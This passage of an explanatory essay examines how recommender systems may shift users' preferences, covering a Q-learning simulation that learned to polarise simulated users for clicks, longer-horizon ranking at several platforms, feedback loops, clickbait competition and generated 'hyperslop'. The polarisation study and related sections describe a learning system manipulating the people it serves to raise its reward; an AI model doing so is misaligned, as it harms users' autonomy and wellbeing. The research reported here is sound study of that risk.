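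Three of the published remedies rely on a condition called uninformativity, which requires that the hidden quantity, here the user's preferences, has no effect on the next state the system observes. In a feed, that state is a record of clicks, and the system can learn what users like only because their preferences affect that record.

Another remedy avoids this condition. The designer first builds a model of the user's preferences and then rewards the system for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. Changing the user would then earn the system no extra reward. But people also change for their own reasons. Someone who becomes interested in politics after starting a new job would keep getting a feed built for their old interests, and updating the model from their clicks would again reward the system for changing them. A later section covers this difficulty,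 along with penalties for preference shift, enforced myopia and objectives that block the causal path.

### Teaching a system to polarise simulated users

To find out whether an ordinary learning algorithm would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender shows one user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. The users start with these probabilities of clicking:

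| Simulated user | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the other side polarise these users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, a random factor that averages more than 1 multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probability at 0.75 because it would be unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side.

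The recommender learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards this sum:

reward just received + γ × best estimate for the next state

The recommender's state contains only six numbers: how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. None of them represents opinions or polarisation. But after a left-wing user has seen seven right-wing articles, more left-wing clicks tend to follow, so the estimated value of that state rises during training. The update rule then passes that higher value back to the earlier decisions to show right-wing articles. With γ at 0.999, those decisions get almost full credit for clicks twenty steps later.

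Large platforms that use Q-learning generally pair it with deep neural networks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best available policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action in each state. A neural network might have settled on a good policy that did not polarise anyone, leaving it unclear whether polarising users would have produced a higher reward.

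They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each user. With the two left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though the user clicked on few of them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user had become much more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with users who had not been part of the training, including one who started with a 0.50 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.05 chance for each of the other types.

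The centrist was the exception and received mainly centrist articles, because in the simulation articles from the other side affect only users who lean left or right. The centrist is a useful check, since the polarising phase disappeared when polarising the user could not benefit the system.

Tampering did not bring a large gain in every comparison. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had earned the highest average reward. This rule did about as well as the learned policy. They take this as a further reason for concern, because retraining kept producing the polarising policy even though a comparable reward was available without it. However, the comparison is imperfect because the rule's random phase shows a left-wing user about three right-wing articles on average, which gives it some of the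 benefit of polarisation by accident.

### When polarising pays

A simplified version shows where the profit comes from. Assume that the system already knows its user, who clicks on agreeable items with probability 0.4 and on opposing items with probability 0.1. Each opposing item multiplies the agreeable rate by 1.1, up to a limit of 0.75. The factor of 1.1 is invented for this example. If the system shows k opposing items first and agreeable ones after that, the expected number of clicks over h steps is:

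clicks = 0.1 × k + (h − k) × (the smaller of 0.4 × 1.1^k and 0.75)

| Opposing items shown first | Click rate afterwards | Clicks over 30 steps | Clicks over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 13.8 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 15.6 | 3.91 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 | 1.00 |

Over 30 steps, the best plan opens with seven opposing items and earns about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for a feed that always agrees. After seven steps it has earned only 0.7 clicks to the agreeing feed's 2.8, and it doesn't catch up until step 13. Over 10 steps, the best plan uses two opposing items and earns less than 2% more than the agreeing feed. Over eight steps or fewer, even one opposing item loses more clicks than it gains.

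The discount factor γ has a similar effect. Showing one opposing item loses 0.3 of a click now and adds 0.04 to the click rate at every later step. If the sequence has no fixed end, showing the item increases total discounted clicks only when γ is above about 0.88.

A long horizon also makes weak influences worth exploiting. Over 30 steps, an opposing item must raise the agreeable rate by about 2.6% to be worth showing. Over 1,000 steps, which a heavy user of short videos could reach in a few days, a rise of less than 0.1% is enough. This assumes the change is permanent. If tastes drift back within a day, a month-long horizon adds little incentive to influence them.

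### What the simulation leaves open

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the experiment is not evidence that real people react this way. It does show that a standard algorithm can find such an effect and use it without being instructed to. They based the effect on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. But the simulation also assumes that people who become more partisan will click on more partisan articles, and they might not.

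The simulation also has only three sources and 30 steps, so a plain Q-learning system can try almost everything, while a real feed chooses among millions of items. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and call for tests with more sources, longer sequences, and users whose interests also change for reasons outside the feed. A follow-up, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), simulates systems whose designers intend to polarise or depolarise people. Sparr states that the work is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it was possible with the methods of the time.

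The person who asked *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would tamper with users' preferences but doubts that present ones do. They argue that changing what people want is hard, and that any benefit would be too small to detect amid the noise and much smaller than the benefit of showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel may make their next clicks easier to predict, but it gives them information and need not change their preferences.

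The point about noise is strong for a single recommendation but weaker for a whole ranking policy, because a large platform can average over a huge number of people. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Instagram in which each version of the ranking received 3% of traffic. One week of data was enough to measure changes in how often people opened the app to within about 0.02%. If a new policy changed people's habits enough to increase visits by even 0.05%, Meta could detect the increase, though not necessarily its cause.

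Tampering is also difficult to recognise from the outside. X's promotion of posts at odds with users' values, described earlier, resembles the polarising phase of the simulation, but a system that does not plan ahead could produce the same pattern if it gave replies a large weight.

### How far ahead deployed feeds look

The remaining objection is that many deployed rankers have been myopic, in which case Russell's argument would not apply to them. This was true of much of the industry for a long time. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says rankers commonly show the item with the highest predicted chance of brief engagement from the user. Some large services did use reinforcement learning, but in limited roles. Facebook experimented with it for adjusting notifications. YouTube used it in its main recommender and published the work in 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)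 calls this the cleanest public case. The system chose among roughly a million videos, and YouTube judged it by viewing time. It made only some of the recommendations, and it learned largely from logs of what other systems had shown, because testing a choice meant showing a video to a real user.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show companies extending the horizon in several ways, often without reinforcement learning.

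Instagram's main feed scores each post with a myopic formula which, like X's, is a weighted sum of predictions about that post. But Meta tunes the weights through live experiments that measure effects over a longer period. For five of the six additions that Chen and colleagues studied, the main test was whether people opened the app more often. One of the six changes how the ranking uses the predicted chance that a viewer will share a post outside Instagram. Using both the original and adjusted forms of that prediction raised outside shares by 59% and visits by 0.088%, compared with leaving it out. The experiments ran for 12 to 17 days, so the tuning favours whatever brings people back within about two weeks. If some set of weights made people more quarrelsome in that time, and quarrelsome people opened the app more often, the tuning would favour those weights even though the formula is myopic.

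Pinterest builds the later behaviour into the score itself. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that return visits are a poor training signal because they are rare and late, and because it is hard to say which recommendation caused them. They add that full reinforcement learning needs very large amounts of interaction data and reward designs that may not transfer from one part of the service to another. Pinterest instead gives each recommended image credit for what the user does afterwards in the same session:

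downstream reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ the value of the one after that, and so on. If saving and downloading are each worth 1 and γ is 0.9, an image that leads to an immediate save and a download two actions later has a total value of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Models learn to predict this total from past sessions, and the ranking formula adds the prediction to its estimates of immediate responses.

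Wang and colleagues chose these rewards partly because people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes returned a median of about 2.2 hours earlier than the rest. This is a correlation, and enthusiastic users might both browse longer and return sooner whatever the feed showed. In live tests, which are better evidence, rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. Pinterest now uses downstream rewards on its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

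Some of Pinterest's results support the case for looking ahead. One of its rewards penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once. In a month-long test, this penalty reduced the rates at which people hid and reported images, while total time rose by 0.35%. An earlier version, which treated any image abandoned within one second as a failure, had improved the home feed's overall figures. Pinterest found only through longer measurement that less frequent users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. It then set a threshold of half a second for those users.

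Another Pinterest reward encourages new interests by doubling, during training, the weight of images that users engaged with and that resemble none of their established interests. The share of weekly users active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18%. The reward is meant to improve retention by changing what people like, but it favours variety, whereas Russell's argument implies a shift towards whatever is easiest to serve. The direction of the change depends on which later behaviour the company rewards.

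In *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, that looks further ahead. It credits each video with part of the viewing that follows it in the session. It also tracks how much people watch videos by the same author over seven days, giving later viewing less weight. They chose seven days because interest usually levels off by then. They too predict long-term value with an ordinary supervised model, because they found that reinforcement learning tends to be unstable and expensive in production.

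Avoiding reinforcement learning does not remove the incentive to tamper. In the worked example above, suppose a supervised model learns from logs how many clicks follow each kind of item. If it counts all 30 steps, an opposing item at the start is worth 0.1 + 29 × 0.44, or about 12.9 clicks, while an agreeable one is worth 12. The model would rank the opposing item higher without planning. If it counts only the first item and the next five, the totals are 2.3 and 2.4, and the agreeable item wins. The incentive depends on how long the system keeps counting, and by that measure Taobao's seven days leave more room for tampering than Pinterest's single session.

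Other services do train with reinforcement learning, mostly within a session. *RecoMind* (2025) compared such a system with a myopic one in a test covering 40 million users of a video platform. People watched 8.85% more videos, and "long" watches (at least ten seconds) rose by 15.81%. These are large effects for a live test, but they only measure engagement, which could have risen because the recommended videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applied a similar idea to the earlier stage that gathers candidates. In its estimates from logged data, training on the whole session did better than supervised alternatives.

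The Chinese short-video service Kuaishou has gone furthest. In one test there, *SWIM* (2026) used information about whole sessions to choose among about 70 possible orderings of a feed. Time in the app rose by 0.351%, which is at least 25 seconds per user per day, since users average more than two hours a day. A seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.048%.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system at Kuaishou. It uses reinforcement learning to increase the total value of a viewer's interactions with a particular creator, which can be separated by long and irregular gaps. The rewards follow a progression from clicking on the creator's item to watching it properly, following the creator and sending a gift. Li and colleagues want to strengthen the "mutual stickiness" of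 viewer and creator, so the system deliberately tries to change the viewer's attachment. In live tests, it increased user satisfaction, as they measured it, and the platform's profits.

Sparse and incomplete data remain an obstacle to planning on this scale. Gifts follow only about 0.01% of interactions, and engineers could link one interaction to the next for the same viewer and creator in Kuaishou's logs only 47% of the time. To fill the gaps, Li and colleagues trained another model to predict what the record of viewer and creator will look like at their next encounter, given what the system does now. They built it to complete the training data, not to plan, but a system would need the same kind of forecast to steer a viewer's later behaviour towards a creator.

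## How preferences narrow even when the system does not plan

A feed can narrow someone's tastes even if it predicts nothing beyond the next click. This happens when the person comes to like what she sees often and the feed shows her more of what she likes.

Suppose a viewer prefers gardening videos to cycling videos by 55 to 45, which is odds of about 1.22. Each gardening video she sees multiplies those odds by 1.05, an invented figure, and each cycling video divides them by the same factor. A myopic feed shows whichever topic is more likely to get a click, so it shows gardening every time. Since 1.22 × 1.05^41 is about 9, her preference reaches 90 to 10 after 41 videos, which may be a single evening's viewing.

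If a fifth of the videos are about cycling, four in every five push her towards gardening and one pushes her back, so she drifts three-fifths as fast.

| Share of cycling videos | Videos until her preference is 90:10 |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| One fifth | 68 |
| Matches her current taste | 106 |
| Half | Never |

The third row, which ignores chance variation, describes a feed that starts with 45% cycling and adjusts the mix as her taste changes. This feed still takes her to 90:10, even though it looks fair because it only gives her what she already wants. An even split would hold her at 55:45, but ranking by expected clicks does nothing to favour one.

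### When an interest runs away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gives a general model of this process. It represents a user's interest in item *a* at time *t* by a number, μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. An item can be a single video or a whole category. The number has no upper or lower limit, like the log-odds in the gardening example, which can grow forever while the preference itself stays below 100%.

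They measure how far a person's interests have moved from where they began:

distance = square root of the sum, over all items, of (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))²

Interest is *weakly degenerate* if this distance is certain to pass every limit eventually, even if it falls back in between. It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance grows without limit and does not fall back.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, which people often confuse. In their usage, an echo chamber is a change in a person's interest in something because she keeps seeing it, whether that interest grows or shrinks. A filter bubble is the limited selection the system shows her, so someone with fixed tastes can be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber. In the gardening example, the factor of 1.05 produces the echo chamber, and the share of cycling videos determines the filter bubble.

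To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a user who sees the same item forever. Her interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level above which each exposure has a chance of raising it and below which each exposure has a chance of lowering it. The proof also needs a technical continuity condition. These requirements are easy to meet, since an interest that moved up or down on the toss of a fair coin would satisfy them even without reinforcement.

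Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on the size of each step and a minimum average drift. The average step must be upwards by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downwards by at least that amount once it is low enough. The proof first shows that interest cannot stay within any fixed range forever, because a long enough run of steps in one direction will eventually carry it out. Once it is far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, it will leave again, so it eventually leaves for good.

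A simpler version without chance shows what the result depends on:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) × μ_t + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k and does not degenerate. With b at zero and k at 0.05, interest doubles about every 14 exposures, while at k = −0.05 it halves about as quickly. Jiang and colleagues did not measure k in real people. They chose to study the case where interest reinforces itself and asked how a feed could slow the degeneration.

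### Five feeds compared

They then simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at each step, for 5,000 steps. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on an item when their interest in it is 0, and a 73% chance when it is 1. Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount δ, and ignoring it changes that interest by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

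The study compared five ways of choosing what to show. Two of them, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), are bandit algorithms, which learn what options give the highest reward while continuing to try others.

| Feed | How it chooses five items | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every δ and takes the highest | Fastest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and takes the highest | Second |
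| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and takes the highest | Third |
| UCB | Adds a bonus for items it has seldom tried, and shows untried items first | Fourth |
| Random | Ignores the user | Slowest |

Every feed except the random one soon narrowed both the items it showed and the user's strongest interests to the same few. The Optimal Oracle is closest to the planning systems of the previous section, because it uses knowledge of how interests will change and so gets the most clicks in the long run. The ordinary Oracle uses only the user's present interests, but it also narrowed them.

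Ranking by current interest narrows preferences because it also selects for self-reinforcing interests. The user's interest in an item with a positive δ tends to grow once they like it, so the item stays in the top five. Interest in an item with a negative δ falls with each click until another item replaces it. Repetition adds to the effect. Over 5,000 steps, the random feed shows each item about 250 times, while a feed that has settled on five items shows each at nearly every step.

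Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item in this simulation eventually becomes extreme. Under their rule as printed, this doesn't happen for items with a negative δ, roughly half of the total, because clicking on a liked item moves interest in it back towards indifference. The narrowing doesn't depend on those items, so the comparison between feeds still holds.

Accurate prediction generally sped up degeneration. But when Jiang and colleagues introduced some exploration by adding a little random noise to the Oracle's rankings, the user's interests degenerated faster, because the noise exposed the user to items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the original top five. Adding more noise slowed degeneration.

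### Exploration and fresh items as a remedy

Even the random feed eventually degenerates if the pool of items is fixed, because it keeps showing the same ones. To prevent this, a feed must limit how many times it shows each item, so the pool must grow at least in proportion to the number of items shown.

The simulations tested pools that stayed fixed, grew with the square root of time, or gained five new items at every step. Over 10,000 steps, square-root growth was enough to stop degeneration under the random feed and almost enough under UCB. Thompson sampling needed five new items per step. Both Oracles degenerated at every rate of growth, so new items do not help if the feed is not made to show them. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining a steadily growing pool with continuous random exploration.

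This is harder to achieve on a real feed than in the model, which treats items as independent. A large video service receives new uploads all the time, but a new gardening video may strengthen the same interest as the last one. The remedy would probably work only if the new items included new topics.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested exploration on one of the largest short-video services. Ordinary A/B tests miss much of its benefit because both groups of users draw on the same videos, so a video discovered by one group can spread to the other. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users between the two groups. In one group, the feed reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos until they had gathered a set number of positive responses. After that support ended, 119% more videos in this group than in the other received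 over 100 positive responses within a week, and 54% more passed ten million within three months.

In a separate four-week test, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. Fewer users returned for visits that a survey-based model predicted were satisfying, and the loss grew over time. In a third test, a bandit algorithm explored throughout the ranking for six weeks, and the number of topics users responded to positively rose by 1.25%. These experiments are good evidence that exploration widens the supply of videos people discover. The effect on the breadth of each person's interests was much smaller, and the tests did not measure whether exploration keeps tastes from becoming extreme.

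Exploration can also increase use that a company was trying to reduce. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised campaign on another short-video service. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service promoted clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks afterwards.

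Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected too few responses to correct the error. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the feed then recommended more celebrity videos. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, this would be a filter bubble without an echo chamber. The randomisation gives strong evidence that the campaign raised use, but the explanation is less certain because the clips could also have created some of the interest that the feed then served.

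### How retraining makes people more alike

A feed also learns about each person from everyone else's data, so a narrowing loop can affect a whole population. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this with 100 users whose preferences never changed, so any convergence had to come from the loop between the system and its data.

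In this model, users choose items partly by merit and partly by position. The model multiplies an item's apparent value by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it seems more than 6.3 times as valuable. The recommender then treats the choice as evidence of the user's taste, although its own ranking influenced that choice. After the next retraining, it recommends the item more strongly to similar users, who also find it near the top.

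Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who each chose ten items, with four in common, score 4/16, or 0.25. They compared these scores with those under an ideal feed based on everyone's true preferences, since people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

In one simulation, when the system trained only once, similar users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained after every round, the overlap in their choices rose above the ideal and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much they valued what they chose. This happened with all four standard methods tested, including recommendation by popularity and by friends' choices. Users who got less value from the system also tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour.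 *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) also found uneven effects in another simulation, where the feedback loop amplified existing bias more for women, who were a minority in the data.

People's tastes can become more alike without becoming narrower. In the simulations in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024), recommendations based on past behaviour drew everyone towards the same blockbusters but hardly changed the range of genres each person consumed. Recommending the most popular items within every genre widened that range, though it also made users' average tastes more alike.

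*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic starting data, taken from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening records of 366. It simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommendation methods. On the Amazon data, three of the methods more than doubled the overlap between users when people always followed recommendations rather than never. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one method slightly reduced the overlap. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise found that some methods make shoppers more alike while others preserve their differences.

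Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time under every method. This fits the narrowing models, but the users' own habits must explain part of it, because it happened even when they never followed recommendations. When users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from the items they had already chosen most. By the end, users who followed recommendations more often generally had *more* varied consumption than those who followed them less.

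The loop can even reduce recommendations of extreme material. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who valued items differently. Users who blindly followed the recommendations were led to niche content, but those who could choose seldom picked it because they got little from it. The system could then learn to recommend it less. Evidence from real platforms is mixed, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) notes that systematic reviews of echo chambers have not reached a definite conclusion.

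### Boredom

The main weakness of the runaway models is that they don't account for people getting tired of things. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points out that boredom creates a negative feedback loop. In Jiang and colleagues' simple equation, boredom would make k negative.

A small amount of boredom limits the drift in the gardening example. Suppose that with each video, the viewer's preference also slips back by 5% of the distance it has moved from 55:45, measured in log odds. If the feed shows only gardening, her preference settles at about 76:24 and never reaches 90:10. If a fifth of the videos are about cycling, it settles at about 69:31. Variety only slowed the drift in the original example, but here it also limits how far her preference moves. If the slippage is only 2%, however, the all-gardening feed takes her to 93:7. The outcome therefore depends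 on the rate of slippage, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

Laboratory studies provide evidence for both forces. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) review experiments on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see repeatedly. In one, each additional viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also review experiments on hedonic adaptation, in which pleasure fades back towards its usual level. In one, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

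Both effects can occur in the same person. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes two stages: early exposures are pleasant because they make something familiar, and later ones bring boredom, sooner for simple things than for complex ones. According to *Headlines win elections*, the liking effect is reliable at about ten presentations but can reverse for some kinds of material, especially at 30 or more. The gardening example assumed a constant push for 41 presentations. But these experiments usually repeat the same picture or sound, while a feed can show a different gardening video each time, which may delay boredom considerably.

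Curmei and colleagues simulated how a user's tastes would change under different psychological rules if a feed always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. With mere exposure, the user's taste converged on one item. With a rule based on surprise, interest grew until the user's expectations caught up, then collapsed, and another interest eventually replaced it. With pure adaptation, taste returned to its baseline whatever the feed showed. They did not test these rules on data from a live service.

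Curmei and colleagues also criticise Jiang and colleagues' model for predicting unlimited interest, which they consider implausible. Jiang and colleagues had shown that their results also hold on a scale with fixed ends, where degeneration means getting ever closer to one end. This answers only part of the criticism, because Curmei and colleagues also doubt that real people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time.

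When users bore easily, even a company that cares only about engagement can benefit from variety. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models users who tire of an item and recover when they are away from it. If all the items are equally rewarding and lose their appeal in the same way, the best policy is to rotate through them. A myopic feed would also switch a user from gardening to cycling once gardening had the lower predicted click rate, provided the predictions kept up with her boredom.

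A recommender can show a person a varied feed and still change their tastes. Curmei and colleagues simulated one that offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. When the simulated user came to like what they were shown (the mere-exposure effect), this recommender scored better than a standard method on both engagement and variety, because it kept pushing the user towards new tastes.

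TikTok viewing records fit a pattern of rotating interests better than one of steady narrowing towards a single interest. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, sorted videos into 100 topics and found that people spent about half of each day's viewing time on five of them, but that about four of the five changed from one day to the next. The records cannot show whether viewers got bored first or the feed switched topics first.

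## Content made to fit the score, from clickbait to AI video

In most of the models described so far, the supply of content did not depend on the feed's ranking. On a real service, creators notice which items spread and make more like them. An ordinary A/B test will usually miss this effect, because creators respond to the ranking that most of their audience gets, not to a trial on a few per cent of users. A ranking rule can therefore do well in testing and badly once creators have adapted to it.

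### Two ways to win a recommendation

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a feed's recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming. Quality is effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Gaming is effort that raises engagement while making the item worse for the user, such as adding a sensational headline or an insult. One item can contain plenty of both. The simplest version of the model has three equations:

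engagement = quality + gaming

user's benefit = baseline + quality − gaming ÷ tolerance

creator's cost = quality + price × gaming

The baseline is what the user gains from an item made with no effort, compared with doing something else. The higher a user's tolerance, the less gaming bothers them. The effort required per unit of gaming is below 1, so gaming raises engagement with less effort than quality does. The feed shows the item with the highest engagement among those that wouldn't leave the user worse off, and that item's creator earns 1.

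Immorlica and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no creator could gain by changing strategy alone. As an invented example, suppose two creators make videos for one viewer, with a baseline of 0.5, a tolerance of 2 and a price of 0.2. If the feed picked at random, neither creator would gain from effort, so both would post plain videos and the viewer would get the baseline of 0.5.

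When two video makers compete under engagement ranking, a plain video loses to one with slightly more clickbait, so both add some. At one unit of clickbait, the viewer no longer gains anything from watching. Beyond that, a maker has to add half a unit of quality with each further unit of clickbait, or the viewer will leave. They keep adding more until the effort equals the value of being recommended. Neither maker can settle on a fixed amount of effort, because the other would go slightly higher. In equilibrium, each puts in a random total effort between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely.

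| Ranking rule | Average quality watched | Average clickbait watched | Viewer's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Engagement, clickbait costs 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.66 | 0.01 |
| Engagement, clickbait is free | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

Engagement ranking gives the viewer a better-made video than random choice does, but it removes almost all of the viewer's benefit. The makers gain nothing on average, because they spend as much as they win. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random choice when all users are alike and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or below, both rules leave users with no benefit. Ranking by quality does best, but companies cannot observe quality directly.

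When clickbait takes more effort to make, the quality people see falls. In the table, average quality is half as high when the effort needed for clickbait is set to 0.2 as when it is zero, because creators must put some of their effort into clickbait to stay competitive. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that companies could therefore raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did, since creators would waste less effort learning to game them. In this example, though, the viewer is no better off, because creators add enough effortless clickbait to cancel out the extra quality.

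The results are more mixed when users differ. A video mild enough for an impatient viewer leaves a more tolerant one somewhat better off. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with two kinds of user, measuring engagement by watch time. In these cases, engagement ranking beat random choice when the two kinds were fairly similar and did worse when they were very different.

When an audience is split into many very different groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Each creator can realistically win only one small group, which is too small an audience to justify much effort, whereas under quality ranking everyone competes for the whole audience.

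The model also predicts that gaming and quality will tend to occur together, since users would reject a heavily gamed item that offered nothing else. Immorlica and colleagues checked this with data from a survey of 1,730 people about tweets, using the author's apparent anger as a measure of gaming and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is limited support for the model, because likes are also a form of engagement and a tweet's anger may attract them.

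The model makes feeds look better than they are by assuming that users know what an item is worth before they open it, so they never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. The tennis fan who clicked on a misleading Wimbledon thumbnail didn't know this in advance. The model also makes feeds look worse than they are by assuming that content creators care only about winning recommendations.

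### From creators to generators

Generative AI makes each item cheaper to produce and lets a creator make a different version for each viewer. In the model, tolerant viewers could benefit because creators had to serve several kinds of people with one video. If creators could cheaply tailor a video to each viewer, and still competed for every one of them, each viewer's benefit would be close to zero, like that of the viewer in the table. Immorlica and colleagues do not examine this case, but the conclusion follows from their result for identical users.

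A company that ran both the feed and the generator would not even have to wait for creators to notice what works. Some critics call the result they fear "hyperslop", after "slop", the common name for mass-produced AI content. They describe a loop with four steps:

1. A generator makes videos or songs with adjustable inputs. Some inputs have plain meanings, such as colour saturation or cuteness, and others are just numbers inside the model.
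2. The company changes one input and shows the old and new versions to random groups of users.
3. If the new version gets more engagement, the company keeps it and starts the next test.
4. The company runs separate loops for ever smaller groups, such as teenage girls in one country, and eventually for individuals.

Nobody in this process has to understand why a change works, and the software doesn't have to plan. The generator can also produce things that no human creator would have thought of or wanted to make, so its output may fall far outside the range where engagement is a reasonable guide to benefit, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

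Small gains in engagement compound. If 100 changes each raise it by 1% and the gains last, it reaches 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times its starting level. Someone who watched for 20 minutes a day would then watch for 54.

This calculation assumes that the gains never shrink. If each gain is 5% smaller than the one before, 100 of them raise engagement by only 22%. Viewing time also has a limit. Kuaishou's users already average more than two hours a day, and 2.7 times that would be more than five hours.

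Testing also becomes much harder as the groups shrink. Suppose the standard deviation of viewing time is as large as the average. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 157,000 viewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% gain. With 500 viewers for each version, it would have the same chance only if the gain were about 18%. If one person's responses to clips varied as much, testing a 1% change on that person at 300 clips a day would take nearly three years. A company that accepted weaker evidence would keep many changes that only appeared to help by chance.

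Pooling data across users, as ranking models already do, would avoid much of this problem. Hyperslop for individuals would therefore depend less on A/B tests than on a model that could predict a particular person's response to a video that does not exist yet.

### How much of the loop exists

Large services already rank content for each user, and people have begun to use AI to make content for narrow interests. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* describes makers of AI content moving into ever more specific subjects because generation is cheap and ranking is personal. Its main example is generated Facebook content about the deadly flood in Texas in July 2025. The article forecasts a "hyper personalized feed" with specific content about anything a person could imagine. The flood example shows that generated content follows the news, which is still far from a system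 that adjusts each video to its viewer.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes each put a video generator and a feed in the same app. Both recommended videos based on what people had already engaged with, according to O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. This personalised the selection of generated videos, but there is no public evidence that either company used viewers' responses to adjust the generator automatically, which the hyperslop argument depends on.

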